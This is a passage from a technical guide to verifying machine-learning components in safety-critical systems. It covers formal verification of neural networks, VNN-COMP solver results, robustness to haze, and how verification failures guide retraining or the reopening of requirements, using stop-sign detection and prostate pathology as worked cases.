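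Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which came first in 14 of 18 settings, but that does not explain why the older measures did worse than such a simple rule. The study tested how well the measures rank inputs, which does not settle whether they can show that a test set is complete. Uncertainty scores have a serious weakness for safety work because they rank confident mistakes last. A team that labels only the top-ranked inputs also cannot use them to estimate a failure rate, because they are not a random sample.

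### What verifiers can claim from each result

If the detector misses a stop sign in a realistic picture of light fog, that one miss proves the failure can happen and would violate a requirement that allowed no misses. The stop-sign target allows misses in 5% of frames, so the verifiers should log the fault and then measure how often such fog causes it. If they find no faults, they should count all the altered copies of one picture as a single test, just as they count the frames from one approach to a sign. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues made 7,000 pictures from 100 originals. A clean result on all of them would count as only 100 tests and support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. That limit would apply only to the mixture of alterations the team chose.

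A measured margin supports a claim about one disturbance. For the haze result, a useful log entry would give the number of independent pictures, the lower confidence bound on the score at each haze level, and the conversion to visibility at 80 metres. The vehicle's designers could then compare the margin with the fog they intend the car to drive in.

None of the three adequacy measures can support a claim that testing was thorough, but a low value can be a useful warning. For example, if many training pictures activate a group of neurons that no test activates, the team should check whether those pictures show a condition the tests missed. Even when the values are high, the team can justify stopping only by defending its list of operating conditions, the number of independent tests in each, and its reasons for treating untested combinations of conditions like tested ones.

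## Formal verification: what a proof about a neural network shows

Formal verification can rule out failures at levels between those used in a robustness test, because a solver analyses all permitted inputs together.

### Properties around one input and across a region

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input x never change the network's answer:

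> For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i: label(x′) = label(x)

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and δ is the largest permitted change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.01, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to 1% of the range. The definition doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. A network that classifies every picture as a stop sign is robust on every input under this definition, so verifiers should replace label(x) with the label that a person gave the picture.

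Other properties cover a whole region of inputs without starting from a recorded one. The ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead covers every combination of distance, direction, heading and speed within its limits. Global robustness is broader still, requiring any two inputs within δ of each other to produce nearly the same scores, wherever they lie. To prove it, a solver must analyse two copies of the network at once, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

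### A proof about a network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden units use the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
> y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a requirement limits y to at most 1.5. The simplest approach is to calculate the range of each number in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This neither proves the requirement nor produces a counterexample, so the outcome is unknown. The upper limit of 2 is too high because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1, since x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

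Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the requirement.

A stricter requirement that y be at most 0.8 is false, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. Random testing would probably find a violation too, since 4% of inputs give a value above 0.8. But if the limit were 0.99, only 1 input in 10,000 would violate it, and 1,000 random tests would have about a 90% chance of finding no violations. The split gives the exact maximum, so we can use it to check both limits equally easily.

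A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds and every violation it reports is real. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Range calculations alone are sound but incomplete. Adding splits makes them complete for this network, but on a large network even a complete method may run out of time. In the verification log, a proof counts as "met", a confirmed counterexample as "violated" and an unknown outcome as "inconclusive".

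### Constraint solving and bound propagation

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical solvers try to avoid splitting most ReLUs into cases.

Constraint solvers search for a counterexample. The Reluplex algorithm represents the network as linear equations, plus a rule for each ReLU that links its input to its output. It then uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, but temporarily allows violations of some ReLU rules and repairs the violations as it goes.

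Suppose the algorithm searches the small network for an input that makes y at least 0.9. It can start with every value at 0, then raise y to 0.9 and h₁ to 0.9 to keep the sum correct. This breaks a ReLU rule, because x₁ − x₂ is still 0. Raising x₁ to 0.9 repairs the rule, and the input (0.9, 0) now satisfies every constraint without splitting. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property.

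Marabou, a later solver, can use the same procedure and also handles other functions made of linear pieces, such as max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

Bound propagation improves on the range calculation. The leading solver of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 and 2026 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it bounds each unit with linear functions. In the small network, let z = x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) never rises above (1 − z)/2. Adding the lines gives:

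> y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1

The two z terms cancel, which proves the 1.5 limit without a split. Separate ranges don't record that both units depend on z, so they don't capture this cancellation.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as a lower bound for ReLU(z). With a slope of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, the small network's bound is y ≥ z, which allows values down to −1. Equal slopes give the better bound y ≥ 0. The solver adjusts these slopes to tighten its bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and recomputes them with the conditions added by the split. Much of this work runs in parallel on graphics processors.

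### The ACAS Xu study

*Reluplex* reports checks of ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Some properties applied to only one network.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
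| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

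Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the tightened bounds then made it unnecessary to split the rest.

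They also checked local robustness at five inputs to one network. At one input, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice, but no change of up to 0.025 could. At another, proving robustness took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A team that is short of time can therefore often prove a property over a smaller region, but it must then report that region.

Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 186 checks of the same ten narrow properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three solvers settled all of the checks, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

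### How large a network solvers can handle

The VNN-COMP organisers run every solver on hardware of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main track, or 95%. But 1,080 of those cases used small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and without them the share falls to 92%.

These are some of its results, including a few from the optional track:

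| Network | Weights | What may vary | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | Up to 3.8 million | Every pixel, slightly | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that estimates distance | Up to 68 million | 5 inputs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
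| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The solver settled every case for the 138-million-weight classifier but left 75 unknown for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Difficulty depends on the type of network, how many inputs vary and how much they can change. The transformer and 100-class benchmarks exclude pictures that a basic method could easily verify, so these shares don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary pictures.

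The 2026 competition expanded the main track to 3,373 cases, including the large classifier and the transformers. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

In 2025, a solver checked three compact networks that recognise German traffic signs, the best of which was 96% accurate on ordinary test pictures. In each of 45 cases, the solver tried to prove that a network would classify a picture the same way if each pixel could change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. It found counterexamples in 43 cases and proved none, leaving two unresolved. Each limit applied to nine cases, so the networks failed at least seven of the nine in which a pixel could change by only one level, which a person would not notice.

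### Wrong proofs and proof certificates

Solvers can contain errors too. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice because rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but not on another. They counted 62 answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample with an exact check, and 495 with a tolerance of one in a million. They counted none for α,β-CROWN under either rule.

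SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, it reported 795 proofs under the exact check, although only 433 of the 1,080 properties hold.

Other solvers also made mistakes. One benchmark consisted of 50 cases, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of these cases, and CORA for 18. The α,β-CROWN solver found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the benchmark. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases with the 100-class networks. Since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29 of the same cases, at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be wrong. NNV's methods include one that scales to larger networks but gives only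 probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof may depend on thousands of splits, and a solver that reports only the word "proved" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A proof certificate records the reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the small network, a certificate for the 1.5 limit could contain two lines:

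> If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, y ≤ 1.
> If x₁ ≤ x₂, then y = x₂ − x₁. Since x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0, y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each conclusion follows from the inequalities. It doesn't depend on how the solver chose the cases, so it should reject a false proof caused by a search error. This would be especially useful for a solver such as Vibecheck, since reviewers could trust a short checking program instead of a large body of AI-written code.

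Certificates for realistic networks can be long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) shortens them by removing facts that the solver learned during its search but did not need for the conclusion. The best method in the paper cut their size by 37–82% and the time to check them by 30–88%, but made verification itself 7–20% slower. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. A valid certificate cannot show that the property expresses the safety requirement, or that the car runs the network that was verified.

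### Can a proof about pixels say anything about rain?

Critics of pixel-level proofs point out that the permitted changes are tiny and do not resemble weather. Using DeepCert, a method for testing and proving robustness to haze, Paterson and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on six pictures of speed-limit signs. Pixel changes of between 0.002 and 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make two small networks misclassify the pictures, but the networks classified them correctly until the haze level reached between 0.23 and 0.83.

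A pixel-level proof for changes of up to 0.01 also covers white haze up to level 0.01, because haze at level ε lightens a black pixel by ε. For a sign 80 metres away, the approximation that converts haze levels to visibility gives about 24 kilometres at that level, so the proof covers only the slight haze of a clear day.

DeepCert avoids this problem by proving a property about haze itself. Its haze formula fixes the original picture and the haze colour, so only the haze level ε varies. Marabou searches the haze levels from 0 to a chosen limit for one at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If there is none, the network classifies the picture correctly at every level up to the limit.

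Formal verification can be worth the effort because it can find failures that the halving search misses. For one image from a dataset of common objects and animals, the search put the first failure at a haze level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network was still wrong at 0.15, right at 0.18 and wrong again at 0.365. The search had tried 0.5 and then 0.25, where the answer was correct, so it never tried lower levels. For an object 80 metres away, the network would first fail when visibility dropped to about 3.2 kilometres, rather than about 530 metres.

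In each of two studies, the proofs covered only 30 pictures and small networks. The two sign classifiers that Paterson and colleagues formally verified were 82% and 85% accurate. They tested their most accurate classifier, which reached 98.8%, but did not formally verify it. They also tested the effects of blur and contrast without proving anything about them, and left raindrops on the lens for later work. Current solvers could probably prove haze properties for much larger networks, because only one number varies. The competition's image generators had up to 68 million weights and five varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 21 cases. But a stronger solver would not reduce the difference between uniform artificial haze and real fog.

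When a disturbance such as rain has no convenient formula, engineers can train a generative network to produce disturbed pictures and feed its output into the classifier. A proof then covers every picture the generator can produce within a chosen range of settings. In a 2025 benchmark that used this method to slant handwritten digits, three solvers settled all 72 cases and proved 65 of them. For rain, a team would still have to show that the generated pictures include the kinds of rain the car will encounter.

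Camera movement is also a realistic disturbance, but the range of movement a proof covers can be too small to matter. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 properties about slight camera movements or rotations for networks that recognise indoor objects. A typical movement was a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond.

Solvers can also prove properties of object detectors. One benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence under any small change to the pixels. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 such cases. The property resembles a requirement not to miss a stop sign, but it does not cover false detections. A team verifying a stop-sign detector would also need to prove a limit on position error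 and replace the pixel changes with fog or another condition from its requirements.

### Can proofs about samples cover the operating domain?

Suppose a team proves that its detector finds the sign in 299 photographs at every haze level up to 0.5. Even if the team's model of fog is perfect, the proofs do not directly show that the detector will find the sign in a photograph of a different junction.

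The team can narrow this gap by treating each proof as a test. If the 299 photographs are an independent random sample and the solver succeeds on all of them, the team can be 95% confident that it would succeed on more than 99% of similar photographs. This is stronger than passing 299 ordinary tests, because each proof covers a range of haze. The result is still statistical and depends on how the team chose the photographs.

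The team must count unknown outcomes as failures, because the images for which the property is hard to prove may be the ones where the model is closest to making a mistake. Verification of the 100-class networks produced 100 proofs, 29 violations and 71 unknown outcomes. Leaving out the unknown outcomes would suggest that the property holds in 78% of cases, but the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 86%.

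If a system has only a few inputs, a solver may be able to cover its whole domain. In one benchmark, networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights certify whether a controller keeps a machine within safe limits. Each property must hold in every state within set bounds. The solver α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving 6 and refuting 6.

Engineers have tried to put camera systems into this form by using an image generator. One benchmark joins a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that change how the surroundings look. In 59 of 60 cases, several solvers proved that the steering output stays close to that of a simpler model throughout a region of these inputs, including positions from which nobody took a photograph.

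The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot describe every puddle, shadow and worn marking on a real taxiway. A team could measure this gap by taking new photographs from known positions and searching for generator settings that reproduce each one. The proofs would not cover any photograph the team could not reproduce, so the team would have to test the network on such images separately.

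## How a verification result shows which earlier work to reopen

An engineer can usually trace a failed test of conventional software to particular lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to work out how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing.

Their guidance allows a team to return to model learning, data management or the ML safety requirements, "depending upon the nature of the findings". Paterson and colleagues advise analysing the conditions in which violations occur before deciding whether to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data. In the BSI use case, Hawkins adds that the team could renegotiate requirements with the vehicle's designers, for example by having the car operate only up to a certain level of fog. Ashmore and colleagues expect the verification result to determine which earlier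 activities to repeat, but they list finding a general way to use such results to improve a model as an open challenge.

None of these sources gives a complete rule for choosing what to reopen. The following steps combine their advice with standard diagnostic methods from machine learning, and are not a published procedure:

1. Check the test itself, including its labels, scoring software, requirement and inputs.
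2. If the result is inconclusive, gather more evidence, or decide that the model's margin is too small to be worth proving.
3. If the violation is real, find the conditions in which it occurs and run tests that separate the possible causes.
4. Reopen the earliest stage that contains the cause, and repeat the later stages that depend on it.

### Checking the test first

A fault in the scoring software can make a good model fail verification. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) examined problems in evaluation harnesses, the programs that run models on test inputs and score the outputs. Of the problems caused by algorithmic errors, 54.3% arose while the software was scoring outputs or combining the scores. This figure doesn't measure how often a failed verification is a false alarm, but checking the software takes little work. Verifiers can submit the correct labels as if they were the model's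 outputs, which should give a perfect score, and then submit no detections, which should give zero. They can also run the developers' internal test data through their own software. If the score differs from the one the developers reported, the two teams may be resizing or adjusting the images differently.

Labels need the same scrutiny. The stop-sign team requires every box to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. Suppose a labeller forgets this rule and draws a box around only the visible half of a sign. If the detector correctly boxes the whole sign, its box will have an IoU of 0.5 with the label and will fail at any higher threshold.

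Auditors should check a random sample of the detector's apparent successes as well as its failures, without knowing which images it failed on. Auditing only the failures can make the model look better than it is. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 1,000 signs, and an audit of those 60 finds that 15 were correct detections with bad labels. Correcting these lowers the miss rate from 6% to 4.5%, below the 5% limit. But bad labels can also hide errors, as when the labeller and the detector both box only the visible half of a sign. If the team audits a random 188 of the 940 apparent successes and finds four such errors, it should expect about 20 among all 940, which raises the corrected miss rate to about 6.5%.

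The input may also lie outside the operating domain. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, separate valid failures, which occur in conditions the system should handle, from spurious ones, which do not. In their simulated braking system, they counted a missed pedestrian in 50% fog as a valid failure because a car could plausibly meet such fog. They took failures in extreme fog as a sign that the operating domain needed clearer limits. A team should write down these limits before testing, because otherwise it could dismiss any awkward failure as unrealistic.

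### When the result is inconclusive

More tests may settle an inconclusive result, but the number needed depends on how far the model's true error rate is below the required limit. Suppose the stop-sign detector's true miss rate is 4%. The team needs about 2,700 independent tests to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 4.8%, the team needs about 72,000. In that case, improving the detector would probably take less effort than testing it further, so an inconclusive result can also be a reason to reopen model learning.

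If a solver ran out of time, the team can give it longer, use a stronger solver or prove the property over a smaller region. More data won't help, but the team can ask the developers for a model that is easier to verify.

Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which more verification data does help. A neural network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Verifiers test it at evenly spaced values and find that it operates safely at all but three points. They may then need more data around those points to find the exact conditions that lead to violations.

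If the measurements are right, those three points violate a requirement to be safe throughout the range, but the verifiers don't know how far the unsafe conditions extend. Suppose they tested at intervals of 5°C, and the network underestimated the stopping distance at 0°C but not at −5°C or 5°C. The unsafe range could be a fraction of a degree wide or almost 10 degrees wide. Testing at one-degree intervals would give a more precise estimate, and the verifiers could vary humidity and precipitation in the same way.

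The pattern of failures would also suggest a cause. Failures across a range of temperatures around freezing in wet weather would suggest that the development data contained too few icy roads. Three isolated failures in unrelated conditions would suggest that the network had fitted noise in its training data or that someone had recorded the true distances wrongly. The verifiers should leave these extra tests out of any estimate of the overall failure rate.

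### From symptoms to causes

Once the team has established that a violation is real, it can use the pattern of errors to choose its next test.

| What the team observes | Possible causes | How to separate them | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs poorly even on its development data | An unsuitable or badly trained model; wrong labels | Learning curve; label audit | Model learning; data management if the labels are wrong |
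| It does well on internal tests but poorly on verification data | Developers overfitted their choice to the internal tests; the development data is not relevant enough | New test data from the developers' source; ablation | Model learning; data management |
| Failures are concentrated in one condition | Missing data; a sensor limit; an unsuitable model; chance | Error rates by condition; retraining with more data; people's performance on the same images | Data management, model learning or the system's design |
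| The model meets every requirement but the system behaves unsafely | A weak or missing requirement; a fault elsewhere in the system | Analysis of counterexamples by replaying the event with substituted outputs | ML safety requirements; the rest of the system |
| Someone finds a possible harm that the requirements do not address | An incomplete hazard analysis; a change in how people use the system | Comparison with the hazard log | Safety assurance scoping |

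#### Poor performance on development data

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples, both for the images the model trained on and for images it has not seen. Suppose the developers train two detectors and measure these miss rates:

| Training images | Detector A, training images | Detector A, new images | Detector B, training images | Detector B, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
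| 5,000 | 6% | 11% | 1% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 9.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 9% | 9% | 2% | 7% |

Detector A makes as many errors on its training images as on new ones, and doubling the data now barely reduces its errors. More images of the same kind are unlikely to bring its error rate below 5%. Detector B has learned its training images well and is still improving on new ones, so more data is a reasonable next step.

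Wrong labels could produce the same curve as detector A's. To check, the team can have a second group label a few hundred randomly chosen training images. If the two groups disagree on about 9% of the signs, the labels may be the problem, but if they disagree on 1%, the developers should look at the model. Low training error doesn't prove that the labels are right, because a large network can memorise wrong ones.

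Choosing what to change in the model is mostly trial and error. Ashmore and colleagues found methods that use verification results to guide data collection, but none that use them to choose a type of model or its training settings. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking in the model development log, where the developers record their decisions. The log might show that the developers raised the detector's confidence cut-off to reduce false detections. That choice could explain the missed signs, and they could test a lower cut-off without retraining.

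#### Good internal results and poor verification results

Because verification data is deliberately difficult, the team should compare internal test and verification results separately for each condition. For example, the detector might miss 3% of signs in the internal test images and 8% in verification images with the same weather and lighting.

The developers can then collect new images from the same source as their original data and test the selected detector on them once. If it misses about 8% of the new signs, they probably overfitted their choice to the internal test data. They should replace that data and select a model again. If the detector still misses about 3%, the verification images must differ from the development data in a way that affects detection, and the development data doesn't represent the operating domain well enough.

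An ablation can identify the difference by removing or changing one factor at a time. The team could crop UK images to put the sign on the right, as in most German images, and see whether the miss rate falls. It could also photograph the same signs with both cameras. Hawkins's developers also started from a network built for an autonomous truck, whose camera may have been mounted higher than the car's. Training another version from different starting weights would show whether that starting point matters.

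Even when the data is at fault, collecting more of it may not fix the problem. Paterson and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Adding 10,000 German images would not make up for a lack of images of UK roads, and adding images of heavy rain would not correct badly drawn bounding boxes.

#### Failures concentrated in one condition

Hawkins and colleagues describe an image classifier that was less accurate than expected on internal tests. The team analysed the errors and found a higher failure rate in bright sunlight, which might lead it to collect more sunny images. The comparison must use failure rates rather than counts, because sunny images could account for most of the errors just because they are the most common.

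Some groupings will occur by chance. The stop-sign requirement lists 21 levels of weather, lighting and other features. If the detector performed equally well at every level, and the team flagged any result with a 5% or lower probability of occurring by chance, the team would still expect to flag about one level. The team should confirm a pattern on new images before spending money on it. It should also check what else the failing images have in common. If all the sunny images came from one camera, the camera might be the cause.

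To tell missing data from a sensor limit, the team can ask people to look for signs in the same images the detector received. If they find the signs easily, the images contain enough information, and the developers should be able to improve the data or the model. If they cannot, a sensor limit is more likely, but this evidence is weaker because a network may be able to use faint patterns that people overlook.

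#### Unsafe behaviour from a model that meets its requirements

Suppose the detector passes every check, but in simulation the car fails to stop at a junction. The team can replay the approach with perfect detections. If the car still fails to stop, the fault is elsewhere, such as in the braking software. If it stops, the team can replay the approach with simulated detections that only just satisfy the requirements, including long runs of missed frames. If the car then fails to stop, the requirements are too weak, and training the detector to meet them by a wider margin may not remove the danger. The team should return to Stage 2 and limit consecutive missed frames.

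### A supposed failure in heavy fog

Suppose the verifiers test the stop-sign detector in real fog with a visibility of 100 metres, using one image from each of 400 approaches. The detector misses 4 of 200 signs (2%) within 40 metres and 80 of 200 (40%) between 40 and 80 metres. The labels are correct and the operating domain includes such fog, so the violation is real. The haze curve could not rule it out, because a sign 80 metres away in this fog is well beyond the haze level that the curve supports.

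The easiest next test uses the images the verifiers already have. The verifiers ask people to find the signs in these images, mixing in foggy images that contain no sign so that people cannot score well by guessing. Meanwhile, the developers check how the detector performs on their own foggy images.

Suppose people find 97% of the distant signs, while the detector misses 40% of them in real fog but only 6% in the developers' artificial fog. The detector may have learned to cope only with the artificial fog. The developers collect real foggy images and retrain it. The miss rate falls to 25% with 500 additional approaches, 15% with 1,000, and 8% with 2,000. This steady improvement would justify collecting more data.

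If people found the signs but the detector missed many of them even in foggy images it had trained on, a different model would be the better choice. The problem might be resolution. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the sign is only about five pixels wide. The developers could test this explanation by running the detector on full-resolution crops around the signs. If most of the misses disappeared, they would have a good reason to choose a model that accepts larger images, provided the car's computer could run it fast enough.

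Suppose instead that people find only 45% of the distant signs. At 80 metres, this fog leaves about 9% of a sign's original contrast, and camera noise may hide what remains. More photographs or a larger network can't restore information the camera didn't capture. The designers could try a better camera or another source of information. Hawkins mentions combining detections with the car's GPS location to estimate how likely a stop sign is. The car could use a map to anticipate permanent signs, but it would still need another way to find temporary ones at roadworks.

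If no suitable sensor exists, the designers may have to restrict where or how the car drives. They could exclude fog this dense, but slowing the car down might be enough. At 40 kilometres an hour, with a one-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 27 metres to stop. Within 40 metres, the detector misses 2% of signs in the sample, with an upper bound of about 4.5%. A car 40 metres from a sign therefore has about 13 metres, or just over a second, in which to detect it and still stop in time. The safety analysts would have to decide whether that is long enough and write a new requirement for foggy conditions.

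Either restriction works only if the car can recognise dense fog. Hawkins describes software that rejects unsuitable images before they reach the detector and could trigger a safe fallback. That software would need its own requirements and tests. The designers must also know about the detector's weakness, so Hawkins calls for developers to report any requirement that the model meets in only part of its input space.

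### Retraining on failures

In counterexample-guided data augmentation, developers choose new training examples using failure tables like those Ashmore and colleagues describe. They should work from the verifiers' description of the failures, not from the verification images.

Bennaceur and colleagues tested several remedies on the same set of failures. They simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians detected by a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, trained on ordinary photographs. The detector consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking. In 50% fog, it missed children every time and sometimes detected adults late.

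| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the detector | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking persisted in short-distance encounters |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures involving children and fog remained |
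| Partial braking at 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |

These results suggest that the original data was the main problem, though its lack of children may not be the reason. The detector had originally trained on photographs, whereas the new examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so training on any 1,000 simulated pedestrians might have helped. Training another copy of the detector on 1,000 simulated adults would separate the two explanations.

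The comparison between 1,000 examples and 50 failures has a similar weakness, because it changes both the number and the kind of examples. Training on 50 randomly chosen examples from the larger set would show whether failures are poor training examples or 50 examples are too few. The fog result also needs a larger test, because the original experiment used five runs for each type of pedestrian, and five successes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

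Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking with the larger detector on its processing time, 7.22 milliseconds per image compared with 5.62 for the smaller one. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The extra time is therefore unlikely to explain the late braking unless it caused a longer delay elsewhere in the system. A team in this position should time the whole chain from camera to brakes before rejecting the larger model.

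Partial braking changed the system but not the detector. This is a useful example of how designers can compensate for a known weakness, although 2 collisions in 25 runs would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 23%. Braking at low confidence is also likely to cause more needless stops. An earlier change to the model and its thresholds had reduced missed children but increased unnecessary braking, so after a change a team must recheck requirements that the model previously met.

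### Changing the weights directly

Model repair changes a network's weights or structure to remove a known violation, usually without full retraining. The two-input network from the section on formal verification shows why this is difficult. For the input (1, 0), its output y = h₁ + h₂ is 1, which violates the requirement that y be at most 0.8.

An engineer could multiply both output weights by 0.8:

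> y = 0.8h₁ + 0.8h₂

The output can no longer exceed 0.8, which proves that the requirement holds for every input. But the repair also changes some outputs that were acceptable. For the input (0.5, 0), the output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is a new error if 0.5 was correct.

Adding a hidden unit avoids this:

> h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.8)
> y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

When h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.8, h₃ is 0 and the output stays the same. When the sum is higher, h₃ removes the excess and the output is exactly 0.8. The repair changes the output only for the 4% of inputs that violated the requirement. It guarantees that those outputs are within the limit, but not that 0.8 is the right answer.

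This repair is simple because the requirement limits a single number. A stop-sign detector is harder to repair. Engineers could adjust its weights until it found the sign in 50 listed photographs, but the same weights also process every other image. The repaired detector might still miss the next faded sign, or begin to mistake red advertisements for stop signs. Ashmore and colleagues list as an open challenge the related problem of getting from a counterexample made of tiny pixel changes to a useful remedy.

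### Reopening a hazard analysis after clinical use

The Paige Prostate Suite helps pathologists examine digital slides of prostate tissue. It classifies each slide as suspicious or not. On suspicious slides, it marks the point most likely to contain cancer, maps all the suspicious tissue, and grades the cancer. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) reassessed the suite's hazards during a study in UK hospitals.

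Jia and colleagues drew the clinical workflow and considered how information at each step could be missing, late, incorrect or produced when it should not be. They identified eight hazards and compared them with the developer's hazard log. Paterson and colleagues cite one of these hazards, a map that marks too little of the cancerous tissue, as new. But Jia and colleagues describe it and three others as more precise versions of a general hazard already in the log, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer".

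The map improved safety but introduced new hazards. In an earlier study without it, the system correctly flagged a cancerous slide but marked a benign point on it. A pathologist who had correctly diagnosed cancer then changed the diagnosis to benign. The map reduces this risk by showing all the suspicious areas. In one case from the hospital study, the marked point was benign, but the map included the tumour nearby. The map also included some benign tissue, which is another of the eight hazards.

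Other findings pointed to issues outside the model. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the system, so a result could be attached to the wrong patient. Retraining the model could not fix that, so the team gave each patient's results a unique link. In another case, the system graded a cancer 8 on a standard scale and the pathologist graded it 7. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so this difference alone does not prove that the system was wrong.

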